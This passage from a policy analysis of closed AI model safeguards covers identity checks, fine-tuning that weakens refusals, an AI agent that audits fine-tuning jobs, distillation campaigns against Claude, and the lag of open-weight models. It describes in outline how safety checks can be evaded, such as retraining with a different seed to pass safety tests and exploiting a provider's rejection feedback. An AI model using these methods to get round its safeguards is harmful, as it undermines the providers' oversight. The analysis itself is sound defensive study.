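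These promises are useful, but they do not rule out a theft or a court order. Persona also checks ages for ChatGPT and Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, so a break-in at Persona could affect users of several services. Members of the Cyber Verification Program usually have to accept data retention too, so somebody holds both their identity and a record of their security work. The privacy objection is weaker when a provider checks only people who want access to unusual abilities or whose accounts show signs of abuse. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic started with a "small number of cases".

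The companies decide for themselves whom to trust, and this is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors OpenAI weighs. The company also considers how far an applicant can strengthen computer security in general, which probably favours large and well-known organisations. According to elbalad.news' *OpenAI تكشف تفاصيل Astra.. ذكاء اصطناعي قادر على اكتشاف ثغرات غير معروفة*, OpenAI did not name Astra's testers or its criteria for choosing them before the release. It also planned to restrict Astra's answers for accounts it considered high-risk, without explaining how.

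Anthropic's criteria are more specific, and an outsider could verify some of them, such as a listing in a public register. This leaves less room for favouritism. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and the US government helps decide who gets the highest tier. Shevlane suggests that independent bodies could set the rules of access, which would answer much of this objection. In their published rules, neither company mentions an outside body to which a rejected applicant could appeal.

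## How far customers can change a closed model

A customer who has passed every identity check may still be able to change the model. The fifth premise of the argument for closed release is that customers cannot remove the safeguards. Whether that is true depends on the kinds of customisation the provider sells.

### From instructions to full control

The table lists five ways the software company behind the bookkeeper's accounting assistant could adapt a model, from the smallest change to the largest.

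| Customisation | What the customer supplies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text sent with each request | Nothing in the weights |
| Connected documents and tools | Files to search, software to operate | What the model can read and do |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests with the desired answers | The weights, on the provider's machines |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Example requests and a program that scores answers | The weights, on the provider's machines |
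| Full control of the weights | Anything | The weights and every check around them |

A customer might instruct the model to answer only accounting questions and show it a few good answers. They can also connect it to documents, so it can look up current tax rules, and to tools, so it can enter an invoice in the ledger. None of this changes the weights, so the model keeps whatever refusals it learned in training. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a customer may only need to write good prompts.

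Leaving the weights alone does not make a model safe, since the espionage group GTG-1002 misused Claude without retraining it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example requests with the answers it wants, and the provider trains the model further on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The accounting assistant could learn this way to sort expenses as the company's accountants do. A customer can train on more examples than would fit in a single request, and then save money by sending shorter prompts or using a smaller model.

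Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a grader, a program that scores the model's output. The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether it correctly answers "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half on its explanation, which a second model scores. The method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

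After either kind of fine-tuning, the altered model normally stays with the provider. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers of one of its hosting services download the models they have fine-tuned. The provider can therefore still log requests, run its filters and switch the altered model off. Someone with a copy of the weights can make all the changes in the table without any outside checks.

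### How ordinary training weakens refusals

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them again. Suppose the accounting company trains a model on 500 bookkeeping questions, each with a helpful answer. None of the examples rewards the model for declining a request, so it may become more willing to answer everything, including requests it used to refuse. The company may never notice, because its bookkeepers rarely make requests the original model would have refused, such as asking for malware.

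In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's public fine-tuning API to break down the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The altered model agreed to write malware and hate speech. The researchers also reported that fine-tuning can compromise safety even when users do not intend it to.

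GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, but later work found the same problem in other models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety test results varied, often substantially, for reasons unrelated to the customer's data. For example, two versions of the same model, trained on the same data with the same settings, could get different safety scores because they had different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training.

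This complicates any test with a pass mark. Suppose a provider rejects models that give harmful answers to more than 5% of test requests, and one customer's data produces a rate between 3% and 7%, depending on the seed. A customer whose model failed could retrain it on the same data with a different seed and pass.

A model that refuses less is not always more useful to a criminal. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, but its replies were not especially helpful or coherent.

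### What providers check

A provider can limit who may fine-tune its models. In May 2026, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available but "gated", so customers cannot switch it on themselves.

The next check is an automated screen that OpenAI runs on every training file before training begins. At Microsoft, the training job fails if the screen finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer pays nothing and learns which categories of harm caused the failure.

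Both companies then test the altered model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. This can help an honest customer repair the data, but it can also help someone trying to get a harmful model through.

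Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can monitor it like any other. Filters outside the model are especially useful because fine-tuning does not change them, so they can still block harmful answers that the model no longer refuses to give.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that determined customers can defeat checks of these kinds.

The checks also stop legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer says that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe although it contained nothing the rules forbid. Another complains that OpenAI blocked a data set it had accepted a month earlier. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model on data that had passed before, and this time the model failed the safety tests. The seed and settings were the same, so the fault was probably in OpenAI's tests. A reply said that OpenAI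 had since released an update to prevent such failures. These are only a few complaints, and OpenAI does not publish how many jobs it rejects or how many of the rejections are mistakes.

### An AI auditor for fine-tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues tried to catch what these checks miss by having an AI agent audit each fine-tuning job before the customer could use the resulting model. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and compare the model's answers before and after training. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or adapt that test to anything suspicious it found in the data. The agent decided the order of these steps and finished by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted every score above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

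The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Eight were adversarial, meaning the training was designed to produce a harmful model, and five were benign. They chose attacks that were hard to spot. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, found nothing in most of the adversarial data sets.

The agent examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400 audits. The study's main result comes from 260 of them, 160 of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. When the agent had all its tools and the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the benign audits, it detected 56.2% of the adversarial ones. The table gives detection rates for several sets of tools at three false-positive rates.

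| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and adapted tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits reviewed by another agent (training data and both models) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

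The standard test alone is closest of these to what providers say they do after training, and it caught fewer than one in five. The agent did much better when it could form a suspicion from the data and then check it on the model.

The result in the row for all tools also depends heavily on a single audit. With 100 benign audits, a 1% false-positive rate is one false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate it would reduce the number of adversarial audits detected from 90 to 10. Having another agent review ten separate audits was steadier. This method used fewer tools but detected almost half of the adversarial models without any false alarms.

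Some of the high scores for benign models were partly justified, because ordinary training had weakened some of their refusals. In other cases the agent misjudged harmless data. It gave high scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease because it mistook the data for medical misinformation. Egler and colleagues add that a strong enough auditor can attack a benign model and get harmful answers, which makes the customer appear responsible for a weakness the model already had.

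### What the auditor would catch in practice

Suppose a provider runs this auditor on 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are adversarial. It would catch

10 × 0.562 ≈ 6

adversarial jobs, and it would wrongly flag

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

legitimate ones. Only about 6 of the 106 flagged jobs would be adversarial, and 4 adversarial jobs would get through.

The provider is in a better position here than when it searches millions of accounts for misuse. A person spending half an hour on each flagged job would finish the whole review in about 53 hours. The customer can also wait for the result, because nobody has used the model yet. An audit with only the training data and both models cost about $1, while the training itself cost $120 on average. Using all the tools costs more, but Egler and colleagues do not say how much.

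The real number of false alarms could be 500 rather than 100, because one false alarm in 100 audits is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The uncertainty is even greater than this because the 100 audits covered only five models. A provider's customers train on thousands of different subjects, some of which may look as suspicious to the auditor as the protein data did.

The 56.2% detection rate probably overstates the auditor's ability too. It is an average over eight known attacks, some of which the auditor caught far more often than others. A capable attacker would choose one that it usually missed, or invent a new one. The researchers tried and failed to distract the auditor, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their figures may not apply to the reinforcement fine-tuning that Microsoft offers for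 GPT-5. They conclude that attackers "can still frequently evade the detector" and that it needs more work before providers can rely on it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

OpenAI is meanwhile closing the service that the researchers used. OpenAI announced three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train new ones.
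- From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job.

Customers may keep using models they have already trained until OpenAI shuts down the underlying model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have the result for about a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini, the only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, to shut down in October 2026. If OpenAI keeps to these dates, every model that its guides list for fine-tuning will be gone by the middle of January 2027. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

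Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses and compared it to having a suit tailored.

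These reasons concern usefulness and cost, and don't support the idea that OpenAI closed the service because its checks were failing. Two customers on OpenAI's forum have suggested other motives, though neither claims inside knowledge. One wonders in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether the company wants to save money, and the other suspects in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it is short of computing power.

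Whatever the motive, the closure removes one way to weaken OpenAI's models. It does not affect other companies that offer fine-tuning, including one that offers it on OpenAI's models.

### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud and sets its own timetable for how long customers can train and use them. According to Microsoft, customers can train new versions of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and use them until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts the model down. Microsoft has also extended training on GPT-4o for its existing customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's company blog, says that hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is Microsoft's own count, but it suggests that some customers still need fine-tuning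 despite OpenAI's newer models.

| Company | Closed models customers can fine-tune | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 | GPT-4o for existing customers, GPT-5 by gated access |
| Google | Gemini, through its Vertex AI service | Managed service for business customers |
| Amazon | Claude, through Bedrock | Managed service for business customers |

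The entries for Google and Amazon come from Sawers and are as of May 2026. In 2024, Anthropic announced fine-tuning on Bedrock for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model.

Most of the models in the table with a version number are well behind the best now on sale, which limits the damage a successful attack could do. Someone who strips the refusals from GPT-4.1, for example, gets an unrestricted version of a model from April 2025. GPT-5 is the most capable of the named models. OpenAI's guides do not list it for fine-tuning, and customers can retrain it only through Microsoft, so OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5 depend partly on which customers Microsoft admits and how well it checks their fine-tuning jobs.

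### What customers lose without fine-tuning

If customers can only write instructions and connect documents, they all use the same weights. The provider can test one model thoroughly instead of thousands of variants, and an improvement to its refusals reaches everybody. If customers can fine-tune the model, each variant may have lost a different part of its safety training, and the provider has to find out which part.

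Restrictions on fine-tuning hurt customers whose needs a prompt cannot meet. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) warn about the dangers of fine-tuning but also make the case for it. They point out that a central developer is unlikely to produce separate versions of its model for hundreds of languages, whereas local groups can adapt one for themselves. Independent researchers also need to retrain models to study how they work. The Kashmiri model in Egler and colleagues' study is one such language adaptation, and it was also one of the benign models with weakened refusals. A check strict enough to reject every benign model of this kind would stop some of the people who benefit most from fine-tuning.

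Only a few customers may badly need fine-tuning. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, who argues that a small group of companies, such as the programming-tool maker Cursor, now train models more than ever. Voss says everyone else has stopped adjusting the model and works on the software around it. If Voss is right, withdrawing fine-tuning would seriously affect a few customers but make little difference to most.

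Those few can use open-weight models instead, and some already have. Microsoft reports that the property company CoStar fine-tuned Mistral's small model Ministral-3B to run the home search on Homes.com, because it was faster and cheaper than a leading model. CoStar did this on Microsoft's machines, where Microsoft can still apply its checks. But Chan and colleagues note that a customer who downloads the weights and trains them privately avoids any filters that a fine-tuning API would apply.

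In the same 10,000 jobs, the auditor would stop about 6 of the 10 adversarial ones and hold up 100 legitimate ones, most of which a human reviewer could release. Closing the fine-tuning service would stop all 10 adversarial jobs, but it would also block all 9,990 legitimate ones. That seems unjustified for a model like GPT-4.1, since the four attackers the auditor would miss would gain little that they could not get elsewhere. For a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, four failures might be far too many, and a provider would have good reason to offer no fine-tuning, or to offer it only to a few customers it knows well.

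## Whether misuse moves to copies and other models

Someone who strips the refusals from an old model like GPT-4.1 gains little if a better model will already do what they want. Similarly, bans, filters and identity checks reduce harm only if the people they stop have no good alternative, which is the sixth premise of the argument for closed release.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. They propose six steps for assessing it:

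1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those protections.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

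They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people because, although Photoshop had long made such images possible, open image models let people without any skill produce them on a phone or laptop. The judgement on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and may well not hold for today's much stronger models.

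The same method can test a closed model's safeguards, by estimating how much more harm would occur if the company removed them, given everything else people could use. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, and recommend examining how good their defences are.

Not everyone will use a substitute just because one exists. Years before Grok, a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Yet once Grok would make such images for anyone on X, it produced an estimated 3 million in eleven days. Many of those users would probably never have looked for a specialised tool, so if Grok had refused their requests, it would have prevented a lot of harm even though alternatives were available.

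Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase in harm. If ten successive open-weight releases each raise the harm from some kind of misuse by 5%, each increase looks small, but together they raise it by about 63%.

### Theft, copying and switching

A provider can lose control of what its model makes possible in three ways.

| How control is lost | What the misuser gets | What the provider can still do |
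|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | The same model, without the provider's filters | Nothing about the stolen copy |
| Another developer copies the model's abilities by distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Block the copying while it is under way |
| The user switches to another model | Whatever that model offers | Warn the other provider, if there is one |

Someone who steals a model's weights can alter and run it as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Google warned in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target companies' AI models and source code. Google called model weights high-value targets for espionage and extortion. The article does not mention any successful theft of a leading model's weights, and weight theft is not among the seven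 kinds of harm in Anthropic's September report. A thief would also need hardware, and its cost for a large model would seriously hinder a small-time fraudster but not an intelligence service.

There is much more evidence about distillation. US officials often call it theft too, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that the copier sees only the model's outputs and never obtains its weights or source code. He thinks the clearest offence is usually the fraud copiers commit to get access, such as opening accounts under false identities.

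### The copying campaigns against Claude

A developer that distils a model sends it a large number of tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some do it with competitors' models. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

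People who copy a model especially want its reasoning traces, the working it produces before its final answer, because training on them can teach another model how to reach an answer. Anthropic hides or summarises this working, but says several companies have extracted some of it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of days in each period.

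| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals alone are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. In February, Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in total, a number DeepSeek would have reached in about four hours at its July rate.

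Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign is the largest it has measured and that Alibaba used the results to help train several versions of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

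An earlier count makes this look worse. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that on 10 June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June. Either Anthropic had found only a small part of the campaign when it wrote to the senators, or most of the copying happened after Anthropic knew who was doing it.

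Moonshot also used Claude to serve its own customers. According to Anthropic, it secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented the answers as output from its own model, Kimi. It also saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded records from hundreds of surveillance cameras to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

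That user had chosen a Chinese model and was using an American one without knowing it. Moving to another company's service therefore does not always hide misuse from the first provider. But Anthropic received the request through Moonshot's fraudulent accounts, and banning those accounts would not have stopped the user from making the same request to Kimi itself.

### Why safeguards do not carry over

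A distilled model learns from the answers its developer collects. Suppose a company records a million of Claude's answers to programming questions. Claude would refuse few of those questions, so the records contain few refusals, and the company can delete those. As with the bookkeeping model in the previous section, nothing in the training rewards the new model for declining a request.

The new model may still pick up abilities that can be used for harm. Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or computer attacks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the copy acquiring some of the original's general reasoning ability, which is useful in almost any field. Anthropic's report gives no figures for this effect.

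Claude's other safeguards (the classifiers, logs and investigators) stay with Anthropic. They do not appear in Claude's answers, so nobody can reproduce them by recording what it writes.

The company that makes a copy can add its own refusal training and run its own filters, so the copy may have some protection, but that company decides how strict to be. If it publishes the weights, users can remove whatever it added. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports another worry, which concerns political bias more than help with weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

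Providers can try to make their answers less useful to copiers, but this may also affect honest customers. When Claude summarises its reasoning, a customer who wants to check how it reached an answer sees less of the working. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that three US security agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This is more troubling, because a customer whom a classifier wrongly flagged would get worse answers and might never find out, unlike someone who loses an account by mistake.

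### Doubts about the accusations

The accused companies have said little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. Alibaba had not responded to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, who said that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress in AI. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic also accused, in September.

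The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. Its Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and said that AI companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The second point is true, but it does not address the allegation that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts for distillation.

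Anthropic said in February that it had identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. These methods are sensible, but Anthropic has described them only in general terms and has not published the account records, so readers have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

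The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency made similar accusations on 8 September. They named six Chinese companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report. This somewhat supports Anthropic's attribution. However, the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies, and the US government has its own stake in the rivalry with China.

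It is harder to say how much ability the copying transferred. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, examined the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments). He considered this substantial, since a comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, contained 20 billion. But he did not believe distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success.

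His reasons were partly about quality. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace those attempts.

The September figures weaken the part of Lambert's argument that rests on quantity. If his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange also applied to Alibaba, its 151 million exchanges would come to

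151 million × 10,000 ≈ 1.5 trillion tokens

at the low end and about 3.8 trillion at the high end, which is 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 set. Alibaba probably did not train on all of it, and the problem of choosing good examples remains. Anthropic also reports that some companies used Claude to score answers and build training tasks. Those uses can help with reinforcement learning, even though the model being trained still has to make its own attempts.

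Sokhansanj also doubted, in July, that distillation had contributed much. He pointed out that DeepSeek's models were among the strongest in China even though Anthropic had accused it of far less copying than Moonshot or MiniMax, and said there was no evidence that copiers had obtained full hidden reasoning. Anthropic disputed both points in its September report, but its larger figure for DeepSeek covers only July, so it cannot explain the strength of DeepSeek's earlier models. Sokhansanj's main proposal still makes sense. He wants CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, what it does to safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. One way to find out would be to train two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare them on dangerous tasks.

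Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people believe about this copying. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, and cheaper models trained on its answers could take its customers. It has also asked Congress to punish Chinese companies that distil American models and to restrict their access to advanced chips. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. None of this makes its counts wrong. But the claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models supports its argument for export controls, and it has much weaker evidence for that claim than for the copying itself.

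### When users switch models

Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the cyberattack skills of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. Fable's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, they judged the safeguards on both weaker. They mainly copied the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 to grade its answers.

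Fable's safeguards delayed Zhipu and kept it from getting the model it wanted. They also shifted the copying to another company's model, which Zhipu might otherwise have left alone. Anthropic could have made Opus 4.6 harder to use in this way with stricter filters, but these would also have blocked more legitimate programming and security work. The bird flu researcher did something similar by moving to weaker Claude models.

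Diverting attackers to another model reduces harm more when that model is less useful to them. Suppose safeguards turn away 100 equally dangerous attackers, and 80 of them move to another model. Total harm falls by 20% if that model is just as useful to them, and by 60% if it lets each of them do only half as much damage. In Zhipu's case, the loss from switching may have been small, because the replacement was another leading company's best model.

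OpenAI's threat reports describe people who used several models, including open-weight ones. The covert campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. In such a case, a refusal keeps one company's model out of the operation but may do little to protect the victim.

Some groups use different models for different parts of the same job. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models for tasks such as handling images. Banning the studio from Claude would hurt it only to the extent that Claude wrote better conversations than the next-best model the studio could use.

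Providers can make switching harder by warning one another. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found about the dating apps, and Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. But when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to warn.

### How far behind open-weight models are

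Someone banned by every provider can still use an open-weight model, so the value of a provider's safeguards depends on how good those models are. Researchers measure this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

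These figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are in practice. Lambert thinks Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open-weight models, approach benchmarks in a way that makes them seem a little closer to the American leaders. A model that matches another on tests can still be less reliable during an attack that lasts for days. The lag in computer attacks may also be a poor guide to the lag in biology.

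Distillation could be one reason the lag is short. The US security agencies say it has helped Chinese companies narrow the gap, though Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. If the agencies are right, these companies have used closed models to help build unmonitored substitutes for them, and better control of fraudulent accounts would lengthen the lag, though by how much is unknown.

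### What four months is worth

Suppose a new closed model can find a type of software flaw that earlier models missed. Defenders can use the model at once to find and repair the flaw in 1,000 vulnerable computer systems. The provider's safeguards stop attackers from using the model, but an open-weight model with the same ability appears four months later.

If the defenders need two months, they finish two months before the open-weight model arrives, and attackers find no unrepaired systems. If they need 12 months and work at a steady pace, they have repaired a third of the systems when the model arrives. The other 667 are exposed, and the defenders repair the last one eight months later.

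One way to measure the danger is to count a system that stays exposed for one month as one system-month. Without any delay, 1,000 systems would be exposed at the start and none after 12 months, for a total of

½ × 1,000 × 12 = 6,000 system-months

With the four-month delay, the total is

½ × 667 × 8 ≈ 2,670 system-months

| How the repairs go | Exposure without a delay | Exposure with a four-month delay | Reduction |
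|---|---|---|---|
| Finished steadily over 2 months | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Finished steadily over 12 months | 6,000 | About 2,670 | 56% |
| All finished together after 12 months | 12,000 | 8,000 | 33% |

In the middle row, the delay lasts a third as long as the repairs but removes more than half of the exposure, because it covers the months when the most systems are still vulnerable. A seven-month delay would remove about 83%. The last row represents something like a power company that must approve and install one large update everywhere at once. None of its systems is safe until the repairs end, so the delay removes only a third of the exposure.

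The calculation assumes that defenders start work immediately. If they wait until the first attack, the four-month delay postpones the harm without reducing it. The calculation also assumes that defenders can use the model freely, but filters meant to stop attackers can also slow defenders, as many found before the verified-access programmes. Finally, it assumes that the safeguards keep every attacker out for all four months, but an attacker who gets in with a stolen API key does not have to wait for the open-weight model.

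### The objection that the lead is too short

Suppose a dangerous ability stays useful to criminals for two years after a closed model acquires it. If an open-weight model gains the same ability after four months, the closed model's safeguards can keep it from criminals for at most a sixth of that time. For the other twenty months, anyone can download a substitute that keeps no logs and that nobody can switch off. Meanwhile, honest customers put up with stored conversations, identity checks and mistaken bans. Safeguards might make things worse if, as Gomes fears, they push people towards models that nobody supervises.

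This objection is strong for any misuse that older models are already good enough for. A romance fraudster needs fluent, affectionate messages, and open-weight models have been able to write those for years. The four-month lead makes hardly any difference to them, though a refusal may still deter someone who would not bother to set up another model.

The argument that misuse moves to copies and other models is weaker where the harm depends on the newest abilities. New closed models keep appearing, so if the lag stays at about four months, open-weight models will always lack some abilities that closed models have. Defenders can prepare for each new set of abilities in turn. The 56% reduction in the example came from a single four-month delay, and a similar benefit could follow each time a closed model gains a new skill in attacking software.

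Some attackers also seem to value the latest models highly. GTG-50020 tried to get an unreleased version of Claude even though it already had stolen access to several companies' models. It would have had little reason to try if an older model had been good enough.

Another reason to keep control of a model is that misuse at scale takes a lot of computing power. An attacker who wants to run a large model on many tasks at once usually has to rent hardware or use someone else's service, and the hosting company may notice. Closing a stolen account deprives the attacker of computing power as well as the model, both of which the victim was paying for.

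Developers can lengthen defenders' lead by restricting access to a model at first. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was on general sale. If copying determines how quickly open-weight models improve, and copiers have to wait for general release, giving defenders the model two months early would extend their lead from four months to six. In the example with steady repairs over 12 months, that would cut exposure by 75% instead of 56%. But if open-weight developers are catching up mainly through their own research, the restriction would not slow them.

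The most dangerous abilities may also take the longest to prepare for. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, and defenders needed five years to develop vaccines and build the factories, a four-month delay would remove only about 13% of the exposure, again assuming steady progress. That could still save many lives. Keeping the ability from attackers for all five years would require every developer that reached it to withhold its weights, and the first company to reach it controls only its own release.

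## Whether outsiders can check a provider's claims

Most of the evidence on how closed providers deal with misuse comes from the providers themselves. A company can have a control without disclosing it, or report one without letting outsiders check that it works.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that moved some requests to a weaker model without notifying the user. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had promised to notify people whose requests it rejected or downgraded over national security concerns. Users could then see when the safeguards affected their own requests, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many dangerous requests still got through or how many harmless ones the safeguards stopped. The success rate Anthropic later gave for its new classifier also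 comes from the company's own tests.

### What case reports and ban totals leave out

Anthropic says its investigators find cases through its detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Its threat reports cover only the cases it found this way and chose to publish.

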